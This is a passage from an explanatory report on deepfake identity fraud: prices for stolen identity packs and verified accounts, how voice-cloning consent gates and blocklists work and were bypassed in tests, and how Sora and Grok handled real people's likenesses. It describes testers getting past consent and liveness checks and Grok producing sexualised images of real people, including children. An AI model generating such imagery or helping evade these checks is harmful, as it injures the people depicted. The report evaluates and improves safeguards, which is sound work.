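With a $30 pack, a $300 account and no labour cost, $p$ is 0.10, or one success in ten. Other pairs of prices from the same survey give quite different answers. (The business accounts come from The Independent, which also reports British packs at under £30.)

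| Pack | Account | Break-even success rate, before labour |
|---|---|---|
| $100 (top US price) | $200 crypto account | 50% |
| $30 | $300 crypto account | 10% |
| $20 (cheapest) | $400 crypto account | 5% |
| £30 | £900 UK business bank account | 3.3% |
| £30 | £2,000 UK business bank account | 1.5% |

These break-even rates leave out labour, so they don't establish AMLTRIX's view that many criminals fail the check. If each attempt costs $20 in labour, the break-even rate for the $300 account rises from 10% to 17%. If it costs $270, the seller has to succeed every time to break even. The $300 price is therefore consistent with success rates anywhere from 10% to 100%, depending on the cost of labour. Reusing packs lowers the break-even rate. A seller who tries one pack at five services pays $6 per attempt and breaks even at 2%, before labour.

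Testing a check directly would give better evidence than prices. The liveness check that Firc and colleagues built missed one face-swap session in 36. At that rate, a seller who used each $30 pack once would spend an average of $1,080 on packs per account, so exchanges whose accounts sell for $300 may be using weaker checks. But the test was small, and the true miss rate could be several times higher.

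Sellers may also get their accounts without using packs. Mitchell quotes a 2025 report by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, which found that organised fraudsters commonly register bank accounts to "fake, stolen, or borrowed identities". Somebody who lends their identity passes the check with their own face. The price of the account then reflects what the lender wants for the risk and doesn't indicate how well the check detects impostors.

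Verified accounts don't have a single price either. Protos' *Verified Kraken and Binance accounts going cheap on the dark web* reports an earlier Privacy Affairs index in which a basic account at the exchange Paxful cost $20, one at Binance $410 and one at Kraken $1,170. Making a $20 account from a $30 pack would lose money, so the Paxful accounts presumably needed little proof of identity. The price of the more expensive accounts probably depends partly on what they can do. A launderer will pay more for a business account that can move large sums without attracting attention.

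Other evidence does suggest that live checks are a real obstacle. LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2026) studied fraudsters' complaints on dark-web forums and listed real-time liveness checks among the controls that interfere most with their work. The company sells fraud controls, but its finding is consistent with the AMLTRIX prices.

Hétu argued that an identity check works by costing an impostor much more than it costs an honest customer, and that a plain selfie adds too little cost to matter. The price of a verified account is a rough measure of the impostor's cost, and a bank can look up what its own accounts sell for. If that price rises after the bank tightens its checks, while other banks' prices stay flat, the new checks are probably working.

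### The trade in finished clones

Most of the finished clones that people exchange are add-on files made by fine-tuning. Hawkins and colleagues counted them in two ways. Through Civitai's data interface, they found 34,439 models that their creators had tagged "Celebrity". They also collected 15,349 variants of two popular image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face, leaving out little-used ones. From each variant's name and description, they identified 2,083 that depicted real people, nearly all of them women.

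The team did not generate any pictures, for ethical reasons, so they could only infer what the models were for from names, tags and descriptions. They also saw only public files. But Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, used a different marker, the platform's flag for models of real people, and found almost the same number, 33,804, or 15% of all add-on files on Civitai. Wagner and Cetinic also had three language models identify the people depicted and kept the answers on which at least two agreed. This produced a list of 8,243 people, of whom actors were the largest group. The method can only recognise people with some public record, so it would miss a classmate or a former girlfriend.

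Uploads of "Celebrity" models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, and kept growing quickly until the end of the data. Users uploaded nearly 2,400 of these models in December 2024 alone, and by then 44% of the new Flux add-ons on the site depicted real people.

Very little of this was trade in the usual sense. Hawkins and colleagues found that creators had received about $1,500 in tips for some 15 million downloads, or a hundredth of a cent per download. One user had uploaded 975 models, while half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one. Wagner and Cetinic point to a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models, and status among other users seems to explain the 975 uploads better than money does.

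Civitai did have a paid channel, where users posted requests, called bounties, and rewarded whoever fulfilled them. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025, of which 323 asked for a real person, 289 of them a woman. The average payment across all bounties was $5 to $6, although some users arranged further payments privately. If requests for real people paid about the same, a custom clone of a named woman cost around a fifth of what a criminal pays for a stranger's identity pack. Nobody had any way to check when requesters claimed to be the person depicted, as happened in three cases, or when one said, only after other users had objected, that the woman in the pictures was their wife.

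#### What the hosting sites have changed

Civitai banned bounties for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues found that the requests continued. The site did more when its income was threatened. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that Civitai would stop taking card payments on 23 May 2025 after losing its payment processor. That month, Civitai banned all models of real people, and it deleted at least 50,000 of them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* describes a similar restriction at the rival site Tensor.Art, which called it temporary.

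Civitai gave uploaders a short period before removing their models, and users copied the models during that time. More than 5,000 reappeared on Hugging Face under names like "LORA" and "Test model". A separate website let people find the new copy of a deleted model by searching for its old name, its old address or its digital fingerprint (a code computed from the file). Hugging Face could presumably have used the same fingerprints to block the copies, at least until users started altering the files. *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article on the news site Transformer, reported that Hugging Face took down some of these models and left others up after the site sent it links that July.

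Voice models have a similar history. TorrentFreak's *Popular “AI Hub” Discord Taken Down Following Copyright Complaints* describes a chat community of more than 500,000 members who shared, among other things, models of singers such as Rihanna and Bruno Mars, until it abruptly shut down in 2023. A commercial site called Voicify offered 3,000 cloned voices. After the British music industry's trade body threatened legal action, the site changed its name to Jammable and kept offering cloned voices, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jammable, formerly known as Voicify, offers 3000 AI models*. More recently, the OECD's *French Voice Actors Win Removal of AI-Cloned Voice Models* (2026) records that 25 French voice actors got 47 models of their voices removed from Fish Audio and VoiceDub, but they needed legal action to do it.

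The bigger threat to libraries of finished clones may be instant cloning. Someone who can undress a woman using a single photo doesn't need to find a model of her. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics studied Spaces, the small apps that people run on Hugging Face's site, and set up some of its own. It found that 73% of the requests it monitored were sexual, that 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, and that 6.7% targeted a minor. According to a senator's letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), 3% of the nearly 500 Spaces the researchers reviewed showed evidence of checking what the app produced, and none checked what users put in. Finished clones may therefore become too easy to get for anyone to sell, as raw recordings have.

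### What would settle it

Listings that offer voice or face recordings without documents, perhaps sorted by the subject's bank, at a price that lasts for months would strongly support the permanence forecast. Sellers who replace selfies that fail, or a tool that tells buyers in advance whether a pack will pass, would also support it, because either would remove the testing problem that keeps likeness data from trading like passwords. The forecast would also gain support if a seller charged clearly more for a document with a selfie than for the same document without one.

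Under the scraping forecast, prices for bare recordings will stay near zero and verified accounts will keep their premium. If accounts fell from $300 to $60 while packs stayed at $30, sellers using each pack once would need to succeed at least half the time to break even, and buyers would have less reason to pay a specialist. The trade would then shift back towards faces and documents. If public collections of finished clones keep growing now that one photo is enough to make a clone, the ready-made models must offer something that instant cloning doesn't, probably a more consistent likeness.

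AMLTRIX's survey took only five days, so it could be repeated twice a year to show whether prices are changing. Better still, a bank working with the police could buy fifty packs and submit them to its own identity check. That would measure the success rate directly and show how many packs were fake.

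## How do consent gates for voice cloning work, and how well do they hold?

Many companies that offer voice cloning require users to pass a consent gate, a step meant to establish that the person whose voice will be copied agrees. The simplest gate is a checkbox. The most elaborate ones have that person read a previously unseen sentence aloud, then compare the reading with the voice in the sample.

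A provider can be sure of consent only if it knows that the subject is present, that the voice in the sample is theirs, and that they agree to what the user wants to do with it. No gate in use fully confirms all three.

### The box to tick

The American consumer group Consumer Reports published the best-known test of these gates, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, in March 2025. Brookman (2025) explained the method to a US Senate subcommittee in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. The researchers chose six companies with free or cheap tools and a range of safeguards, and tried to clone a colleague's voice from public recordings. They easily succeeded with four of the companies (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo), which only asked users to tick a box or make a similar statement confirming their right to clone the voice.

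Lovo's terms of service required written consent from every identifiable person whose voice a user cloned. But Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent* found that Lovo didn't seem to check for this consent. The tool only asked users to confirm that they had the necessary rights and no unlawful or deceitful intentions.

A ticked consent box shows only that somebody clicked it, and the person whose voice is cloned may never know. A user who ticked it falsely has broken the terms, so the provider can close the account or help the police. That works only if the provider knows who the user is, and Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked for no more than a name or an email address. Consumer Reports recommended that companies also collect credit card details, so that investigators could trace a fraudulent clone to a customer.

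The study was small, and Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* points out that it relied on the companies' own reports and that some companies didn't reply. These limitations hardly matter for the consent checkboxes, since one unauthorised clone is enough to show that the company doesn't verify consent when a user ticks the box.

ElevenLabs replied that it already had safeguards, including customer screening, a spoken test called Voice Captcha and a block on the voices of hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*. None of these stopped the researchers from cloning a private person's voice.

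### Live recordings and set texts

Some services accept only audio recorded through a microphone during the session, so users cannot upload a clip from TikTok. Resemble AI had this rule when Consumer Reports tested it, according to NBC Miami. The check did not confirm that a living person was speaking, and the researchers got past it easily.

Brookman rates Resemble more favorably than NBC does, describing both Resemble and Descript as requiring the customer to speak a specific phrase. Brookman therefore counts four services that failed, one fewer than NBC. Both accounts could be right if Resemble asked for a phrase without checking that the recording contained it.

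Six months earlier, Resemble AI had promised "No permission? No voice cloning" in *Our Commitment to Consent* (2024) and pointed to Resemblyzer, its free software for comparing voices. Comparing voices doesn't solve this problem, because an old recording of the right person will still match. After the test, a spokesperson told NBC that Resemble had "robust safeguards" against impersonation.

Asking speakers to read a set text should help, since few people have already recorded it, but only if the provider compares the recording with the text. Speechify apparently didn't, according to tests in Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026). The complaint, which law students at UCLA prepared, asks US regulators to investigate the company. The testers opened free and paid accounts on Speechify's reading app and on Speechify Studio, its product for making voiceovers, and cloned the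 voices of one private person and one public figure.

Studio displayed a script for the speaker to read, followed by a box to tick and a field for a name. The testers found that it accepted a recording with different words and did not check whether the recording was live or the name was real. Users who uploaded a file didn't have to read the script. The clones read out four typical scam messages, including one from a grandchild who needed $5,000 for bail. A clone of Joe Biden repeated the message of a 2024 robocall that told New Hampshire voters to stay at home.

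A consent gate controls only whose voice a user may copy. Preventing the copy from reading scam messages like these takes a separate filter on the text. Consumer Reports had recommended filters for common scam phrases, but the testers found no sign of one at Speechify.

The complaint is advocacy, written by people looking for failures, but a regulator could check each finding in an afternoon. Ben Winters, who directs work on AI and privacy at the Consumer Federation of America, accused Speechify of "doing almost nothing to verify consent or prevent abuse". According to the complaint, Speechify had also left Consumer Reports' questions unanswered the year before, so it can't easily claim that it was unaware of the problem.

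ElevenLabs also uses a spoken test, but its pages differ on which clones require it. Its documentation describes a verification step for both instant and professional clones (the latter are fine-tuned on at least half an hour of speech). Its sales page *Clone your voice in every language, in minutes* mentions Voice Captcha only for professional clones. If the sales page is accurate, instant clones, which are enough for a phone scam, have weaker protection.

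ElevenLabs writes in its documentation that the test can't guarantee the recording belongs to the person making the request, only that this person was present and taking part. The user remains responsible for having permission.

### A consent statement in the right voice

Descript did best in Consumer Reports' test. It required anyone trying to clone a voice to record a specific consent statement. NBC called this "somewhat effective" because the statement is difficult to fake without a clone from another service.

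Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) proposes a more careful consent gate and includes a demonstration and free code. For each request, a language model writes two new sentences. One states that the speaker consents to the use of their voice and names the model that will copy it. The other is small talk, such as a remark about the weather or coffee, which gives the cloning model a wider range of sounds. The speaker reads both into a microphone, and cloning starts only if a speech recogniser confirms that the spoken words match the text.

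In the basic version, the model clones the voice from the consent recording itself, so the system doesn't need to check that the person who agreed is the person in the sample. But this makes the sample short. Thirty words take about twelve seconds to say, and Saygili and colleagues got their best instant clones from twenty to thirty seconds of audio. Hugging Face also suggests a variant that clones from other recordings the speaker has approved. That variant does need to compare voices, but the published code doesn't do this, and Hugging Face lists it as a possible later addition.

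Two months after the complaint, Speechify adopted a stricter gate for software developers who build on its service. Until then, a developer only had to supply the speaker's name and email address. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* explains that the developer must now request a phrase, show it to the speaker and send back a recording of the speaker reading it. Each phrase expires quickly and works only once. Speechify transcribes the recording, compares it with the phrase, and checks that the speaker is the person in the cloning sample. It switched off the old method on 23 September 2026, with less than its usual twelve months' notice, because it considered unverified cloning a safety liability.

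This corrects the central fault that the testers found in Studio. But the new rules cover the developer service, and Speechify's announcement doesn't mention Studio. Voices that developers cloned under the old rules still work. According to Speechify's *Voice cloning consent*, the company keeps each recording as evidence, along with the speaker's full name. The speaker match compares the recording with the sample, but nothing in the procedure checks that the name is the speaker's. Neither page describes a test for synthetic speech.

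Speechify also refuses cloning requests from some jurisdictions, judging by the internet address of the computer that sends the request. For an app built on Speechify, that computer is the developer's server, so the check doesn't establish where the user or the person whose voice is being cloned is located.

Larger companies have mostly required a spoken statement and limited who may clone voices. In 2025, Microsoft required customers to apply for access to its custom voice service, and the speaker had to record a statement giving their own name and the company's. Google likewise limited instant cloning to approved customers and required a fixed sentence of consent. A fixed sentence is weaker than one that changes each time because a recording of it can be reused. OpenAI previewed a cloning model in 2024 but did not release it generally, and argued that such services needed both a check on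 the speaker and a list of prominent voices that nobody could clone.

### One automated gate, step by step

The report on Alania-2, the Turkish speech system, gives an unusually full account of its consent gate, including error rates. Alania-2 has three of the four steps that the strongest automated gate would have.

1. **Random text.** The service picks a Turkish sentence from about three million combinations and shows it in the speaker's browser. The sentence expires after 15 minutes. Nobody is likely to have an old recording of it, so a correct reading must have been produced after the request.
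2. **Transcription.** A speech recogniser turns the reading into text, which has to match the sentence. Speechify Studio lacked this step. Recognisers make mistakes with accents and noise, so a practical gate has to forgive some errors.
3. **Comparison of voices.** The system compares the embedding of the reading with that of the uploaded recordings, and requires a similarity of at least 0.45. When the team had a different person read the sentence, the score was 0.20 and the system refused within three seconds.
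4. **Test for synthetic audio.** A detector, trained on real and computer-made speech, estimates whether a person or a model produced the reading. Saygili and colleagues describe no such detector. Their service does refuse to speak any sentence that is waiting for a reader, which prevents the company's own cloning tool from producing the reading.

The missing step, detecting synthetic speech, is the most important. A good clone can say any sentence, and the team's own clones score well above the voice-match threshold, so the transcription and comparison would accept most of them. Against clones from another company, the gate would be only about as effective as its detector, and without a detector it offers little protection.

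Detectors are also fallible, and NBC reports that they often struggle to tell real voices from synthetic ones. They need examples from the systems they are supposed to catch. Biometric Update reports that ElevenLabs gave the detection company Reality Defender 295 hours of synthetic speech, which now makes up about a fifth of Reality Defender's training data. Sharing samples this way helps protect competitors' consent gates, and it would be good if more providers did so.

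#### How far to trust the error rates

Saygili and colleagues report a false acceptance rate of 0.45%, which corresponds to 11 of the 2,460 pairs of recordings from different people. Their false rejection rate of 0.5% is harder to interpret because the test had only 84 pairs from the same person. A single wrong rejection would give a rate of 1.2%, so the 0.5% can't come from counting rejections. The team may have estimated it from the distribution of scores. Even with no rejections, a test of 84 pairs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. All the pairs also come from the same 13 speakers, which makes the estimate even less certain.

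The conditions were also favourable because the speakers were willing contributors. Similarity scores depend on how people speak as well as who they are. In the same report, telling the model to change its speaking style lowered the similarity to the plain version of the same voice from about 0.91 to between 0.64 and 0.80. A person with a cold, reading into a cheap laptop, could lose much of the margin.

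#### What the gate covers

PatientDesk AI applies this gate only to professional clones. For instant clones, the user just states that the speaker has agreed, and the company records the statement. The company argues, correctly, that professional clones are closer copies, but a phone scammer doesn't need the closer copy. Saygili and colleagues acknowledge the gap and plan live verification for instant clones, which seems more urgent than refining the existing gate.

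The random sentence also contains no statement of consent. It establishes that the speaker was present, but the agreement to be cloned still comes from the user's declaration (PatientDesk does ask separately for consent to compare the voices). Hugging Face's sentence is better in this respect because it states the agreement and names the model. A gate should use both random wording and an explicit statement of consent, which are easy to combine.

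### What the errors add up to

Suppose a service receives 10,000 cloning requests, of which 100 come without the subject's consent. Its gate has a false acceptance rate of 5% and a false rejection rate of 2%. With $N$ requests, a share $q$ without consent, false acceptance $a$ and false rejection $r$:

$$\text{clones without consent}=Nqa=10{,}000\times0.01\times0.05=5$$

$$\text{honest users refused}=N(1-q)r=10{,}000\times0.99\times0.02=198$$

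Of 10,000 requests, 100 of them made without consent, the gate refuses 293. It stops 95 of the 100, but the other 198 refusals, about two thirds of the total, fall on people who had permission. This happens because honest users are so much more common, and the proportion would be worse if fewer requests lacked consent. If only 10 of the 10,000 did, the gate would refuse about 200 honest users to stop nine or ten others.

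Most services let people try again, which changes the error rates considerably. ElevenLabs gives users several verification attempts, and tells those who fail them all that they can wait 24 hours and try again. If a user gets three independent attempts, an honest user who has a 2% chance of failing each one has a $0.02^3$ chance of failing all three, or 8 in a million. An impostor who has a 5% chance of passing each one has a $1-0.95^3$ chance of getting through at least once, or 14%.

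| Gate | Clones without consent, of 100 attempted | Honest users refused, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Box to tick, and everybody ticks it | 100 | 0 |
| 5% false acceptance, 2% false rejection, one attempt | 5 | 198 |
| The same gate with three attempts | 14 | 0 |
| Alania-2's reported rates, one attempt | fewer than 1 | about 50 |

The independence assumption makes the gate look better than it is, because an honest user whose accent the recogniser misunderstands will probably fail all three times, while an impostor with a good clone will probably pass at the first attempt. The last row assumes that impostors read the sentence in their own voices, as the different speakers in the team's test did. If half of them had convincing clones made elsewhere, about 50 would get through.

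The two errors also affect different people. The provider hears from refused customers within hours, and some will cancel their subscriptions. The five clones that got through harm people who have no account with the provider and may not know which service made the clone. One Consumer Reports member with more than sixty years in law enforcement and intelligence fell for a call from someone who sounded like a nephew, though nobody established that the voice was a clone. Because complaints come mostly from refused customers, a company that sets its threshold by counting complaints will set it too low.

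### Documents and human reviewers

A provider can also check an identity document or have an employee review the request. A document establishes a name, which a voice comparison can't do. But a passport contains a photograph and no voice, so it doesn't show that the person pictured is the person in the recording. To show that, the provider would need to check the face in a video of the subject speaking. Criminals already sell documents with matching selfies for about $30, so this check would have the same weakness as a bank's identity check.

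Collecting documents also creates a new risk. Mercor held recorded interviews and passport scans together, according to the people now suing it, and a cloning company that asked for both would build the same kind of archive. It would be safer to check the document, record the result and delete the scan.

Human reviewers can ask questions that software can't, such as what the clone is for and whether a contract exists. Partnership on AI's *How Respeecher enables creative uses of its voice-cloning technology while preventing misuse* describes how Respeecher, which makes voices for creative productions, works this way, obtaining the subject's consent and moderating the content. Its greatest difficulty was telling audiences that a voice was synthetic without spoiling the film or game. Consumer Reports likewise suggested that companies supervise cloning themselves instead of offering it as a do-it-yourself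 product.

A service charging $5 a month can't afford to have people review every request. At ten minutes each, 10,000 requests would take almost 1,700 hours. But a provider could have people review only the refusals. In the example above, that is 293 cases and about 49 hours of work, and without loosening the threshold, it would let in most of the 198 honest users who were refused. Reviewers would make mistakes and persistent impostors would appeal, but this looks like the cheapest improvement available to a service that already has an automated gate.

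### Blocklists of well-known voices

A provider can also keep a blocklist of people whose voices its service will not clone, and compare each new sample with those voices. Unlike the other gates, a blocklist doesn't check for consent. ElevenLabs introduced its "no-go voices" blocklist after the Biden robocall, which used the company's technology.

In 2024, soon after the list appeared, 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* described how reporters signed up for a $1 account and cloned the voices of Joe Biden and Taylor Swift, which the policy ruled out. The block had failed to recognise a listed voice in a sample good enough to clone. That May, Huo (2024), in *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards*, covered another report that found much the same for several popular tools. These results are two years old, and ElevenLabs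 may have improved the list since. By March 2025 it covered hundreds of public figures.

There is a mathematical reason why blocklists are hard to get right. A consent gate makes one comparison per request, between the reading and the sample. A blocklist makes one for every name on it. Suppose a list has 300 names and uses a threshold like Alania-2's, which wrongly matches 0.45% of different speakers. If the comparisons were independent, the chance that an ordinary customer matched nobody on the list would be

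$$0.9955^{300}\approx0.26$$

so the service would refuse 74% of its ordinary customers. To bring that down to 1%, the false match rate would have to be about 1 in 30,000, more than a hundred times lower. The threshold for a match must therefore be much stricter, and a stricter threshold misses more samples of the listed people, especially noisy or altered ones. A longer list makes the trade-off harder.

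Other providers have no list. Saygili and colleagues say that PatientDesk has no specific policy on public figures beyond requiring consent. Speechify Studio had users tick a box to confirm that the voice they were submitting wasn't a celebrity's or politician's, but it still cloned Biden's voice for the testers. The company also sold a ready-made voice called "Mr. President", which its blog had promoted as a "Barack Obama voice simulator". The testers found no evidence that Obama had agreed to it. Customers are unlikely to take the box seriously when the company itself sells an imitation of a former president.

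Even a perfect blocklist would protect only the few hundred people on it, leaving out the woman who reviewed the running shoes and most victims of phone scams.

### Where a good gate still falls short

Hugging Face concedes that someone could produce the consent phrase with a different speech system. A strict service's protection therefore depends partly on lax services, whose clones may be good enough to pass its gate. Better detectors of synthetic speech would reduce this dependence. Raising the standards of the weakest popular services would too, which is a good argument for a common minimum.

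Consent gates are harder to enforce on open-weight models, because users can leave them out. Developers choose whether to add Hugging Face's code around a model. Its example sentences mention Chatterbox, an open-weight model that Resemble AI released in 2025. Resemble can promise that nobody clones a voice on its own service without permission, but it can't promise the same for Chatterbox.

Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, told Claburn that open-source software complicates matters, but that it is still worth pressing American companies to do better. The known cases support her view. The people behind the Biden robocall used ElevenLabs, and a school athletic director in Maryland, according to Brookman, reportedly used cloning tools to fake a racist rant by the principal. Neither case required a skilled programmer, and a gate on commercial services that required the victim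 to read a fresh sentence would at least have forced the culprits to find another tool. Some would have switched, but nobody has measured how many. Professional fraudsters are the most likely to switch, so gates probably do more against spiteful colleagues and pranksters than against organised crime.

Gates also shut out some of the people who need cloning most. Hugging Face gives the example of people who have lost the ability to speak and want to communicate in their own voice again. Somebody with motor neurone disease may have plenty of old recordings but be unable to read a sentence aloud. If they can still speak, their speech may have changed so much that a recogniser can't transcribe it or the comparison rejects it. An automated gate then refuses them even though the voice is theirs and they consent. A human reviewer could handle these cases, perhaps with a video call and a doctor's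 letter, which would be better than lowering the threshold for everybody. People who expect to lose their speech can also record the consent statement along with their voice while they still can.

Better engineering helps least when someone is pressured into consenting. A worker whose employer wants a synthetic version of her voice can read the consent sentence perfectly, and so can somebody with a violent partner. Trickery is a little easier to deal with. One reader of Hugging Face's proposal described near-strangers asking for seemingly random voice recordings, and another replied that an explicit consent sentence would make such requests harder to disguise. That is right as long as the sentence mentions consent, as in "I give my consent to use my voice." Someone asked to read a random Turkish sentence could still think they were testing a microphone.

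The sentence could also state the purpose of the clone and how long the permission lasts. None of the statements described here does either. The Consumer Federation of America suggests having the subject confirm from their own account, which would at least let somebody who agreed under pressure withdraw later in private. Speechify currently keeps the recording as evidence that the speaker agreed, which counts against somebody who felt unable to refuse, because their recording sounds the same as any other.

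## How do image and video services ask for consent?

A voice service can ask the subject to read a consent statement aloud, because it copies speech anyway. A photo includes no spoken agreement, and it looks the same whether or not the person in it knows about the upload. People also have good reasons to upload pictures of others, such as restoring a portrait of a dead grandfather. A wedding photo may show sixty guests, and no service will collect a consent recording from each of them.

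Software can easily detect a face in a photo, but to identify the person, a provider has to compute an embedding of the face and compare it with those of known people, and privacy law restricts this. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids companies to process biometric data to identify somebody unless an exception applies, usually explicit consent. Illinois requires companies to get a written release before they collect a scan of somebody's face. So the provider would need a stranger's consent to check whether she had consented to the use of her photo. Similar rules cover voice embeddings, but a voice gate only compares recordings of somebody who is present and can agree to the comparison.

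A provider that won't identify faces can refuse all realistic faces, require subjects to enrol themselves, or accept the uploader's statement that the subject has consented. OpenAI tried all three approaches with its video service Sora in under six months.

### Sora's cameos

OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates video with sound, on 30 September 2025, with an iPhone app for invited users in the United States and Canada. The app could put real people into videos through a feature called cameos, later renamed characters. New users filmed themselves from several angles and recorded themselves speaking, according to WBHM's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’*. OpenAI used this one recording both to verify the user's identity and to capture the likeness, according to its *Sora 2 is here* (2025). The clone therefore comes from the consent recording,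 as in Hugging Face's basic voice gate.

The provider still has to know that the recording is real. *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* (Ostrovsky, 2025) reports that the detection company Reality Defender got past Sora's liveness check within 24 hours. Its researchers used footage from earnings calls and interviews to impersonate chief executives and entertainers, and succeeded with everyone they tried, though the article doesn't say how many people that was. Ben Colman, who runs the company, said "any smart 10th grader" could work out the tools. OpenAI called them a "sophisticated deepfake system" but didn't dispute that the method worked.

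An impostor who passed the identity check would also have gained the subject's controls, because OpenAI gave them to whoever held the account. A chief executive enrolled by somebody else would have had none of them. Account holders could keep a cameo to themselves, share it with friends or open it to every Sora user (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). They could also withdraw access at any time, remove any video that included them, and see drafts that other people had made but not published. Access to drafts is unusual and useful, because subjects normally learn about a clone only after it has spread.

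At first, owners could choose who used their cameo but had little control over how it was used. 9to5Mac noted that friends could make a person's cameo express political views opposite to their own. OpenAI soon let owners write restrictions in plain words, such as a ban on political commentary.

Few people would think to forbid every use of their likeness that they might object to. The journalist Katie Notopoulos let anyone use her cameo, and a stranger made a video in which she appeared pregnant. The stranger's whole profile consisted of such videos, which Notopoulos recognised as fetish content. Willison, in *Sora might have a ’pervert’ problem on its hands*, doubts that any classifier could cover the enormous range of fetishes.

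OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports that the filters caught 98.4% of nude or sexual test videos that used a person's likeness, and passed 97.6% of harmless ones. That is a good score, although at that rate 16 of every 1,000 attempts to make such sexual videos would still succeed. But a video of a clothed pregnant woman would probably count as harmless, so a better score on this test wouldn't have helped Notopoulos.

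### Martin Luther King Jr. and Bryan Cranston

Sora was meant to block public figures unless they enrolled, according to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025). *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article from the University of Miami Law Review, recounts that the boxer and influencer Jake Paul enrolled and declared himself the first celebrity to do so. Dead people can't enrol, and OpenAI allowed videos of them by default. Users made clips of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy and Kurt Cobain, and of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from the police.

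Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter Bernice asked people to stop making AI videos of her father, and on 16 October 2025 OpenAI and the King estate announced that Sora would block his likeness. OpenAI said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control" of their likenesses. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* reports that other estates could make the same request.

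OpenAI required living people to opt in but left the heirs of dead people to opt out. The King estate has lawyers and a famous name, but heirs who had never heard of OpenAI's app could not object to it. Kristelia García, a law professor at Georgetown, told NPR that acting only after a complaint fitted the company's "asking forgiveness, not permission" approach. She added that waiting may carry little legal risk because state laws on likeness vary so much. California gives heirs rights over a celebrity's likeness for 70 years after the celebrity's death, but not every state protects likeness at all.

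Videos of the actor Bryan Cranston broke OpenAI's own rule because he was alive and had not agreed to them. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* describes how users generated them during Sora 2's invitation-only launch. Cranston went to his union, SAG-AFTRA, which says OpenAI apologised. On 20 October the company, the union and the main talent agencies announced they would work together on stronger guardrails. MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025) describes an opt-in policy that covers all artists, performers and individuals.

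The Cranston videos suggest that an opt-in rule is easier to write than to enforce. To block videos of an actor who hasn't enrolled, a service has to catch names, nicknames and descriptions in the prompt, or recognise the face in the finished video. Recognising faces requires a list of them, which has the same trade-off as a blocklist of voices. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's executive director, said it wasn't feasible for rights holders to find every use of their material themselves.

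### Photos on the uploader's word

At launch, OpenAI also restricted uploads of pictures that showed realistic people. The rule was stricter for developers who built on Sora. In *Sora 2 API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complains that the service blocks any reference image of a person, and a reply quotes the official restrictions, which reject all input images with human faces. This policy is the easiest to enforce because the service only has to detect a face, not identify it. It also blocks harmless uses, including that of the developer, who wanted a character to look the same across videos.

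OpenAI later relaxed the rule in the app. Under its *Creating with Sora safely* (23 March 2026), users could animate photos of family and friends after attesting that the people in them had consented. Consumer Reports had found this kind of check easy to get past in voice cloning, although OpenAI paired it with stricter content filters than it used for cameos, and stricter ones still for pictures of children. Someone who had decided against making a cameo could therefore appear in a Sora video because another user had vouched for their consent. They would not have seen the draft, because OpenAI promised access to other people's drafts only to those with a cameo.

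There was little time to see how the policy worked, because OpenAI announced on 24 March that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes this to a shortage of computing power and a wish to narrow the company's focus. OpenAI also said it would not support video generation in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app and website closed on 26 April 2026, the developer service was to follow on 24 September, and the company will permanently delete users' data after any final export period.

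Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* that civil society groups criticised the lack of redress for harms that would outlast the app. Their criticism is fair, because cameo owners could delete videos of themselves only inside Sora. The closure ended that control without removing the copies that users had already posted elsewhere.

### Grok

xAI's Grok had no comparable gate for photos of real people. Elon Musk's social network, X, built a version of the chatbot into its site, which put it in front of a much larger audience. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could have it alter a photo of a real person by typing a few words. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes users undressing children and putting them in sexualised positions.

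Genevieve Oh's hourly count for 8 January works out at about two sexualised images a second, far too many for people to review. Vergnolle cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, for a figure of at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children. Oh counted sexualised images of anybody in a single hour, so the two figures can't be added together. Vergnolle also cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

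X first warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January, X limited image generation through Grok's X account to paying subscribers. That made users easier to trace, but it didn't protect the people in the photos. Within a week, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

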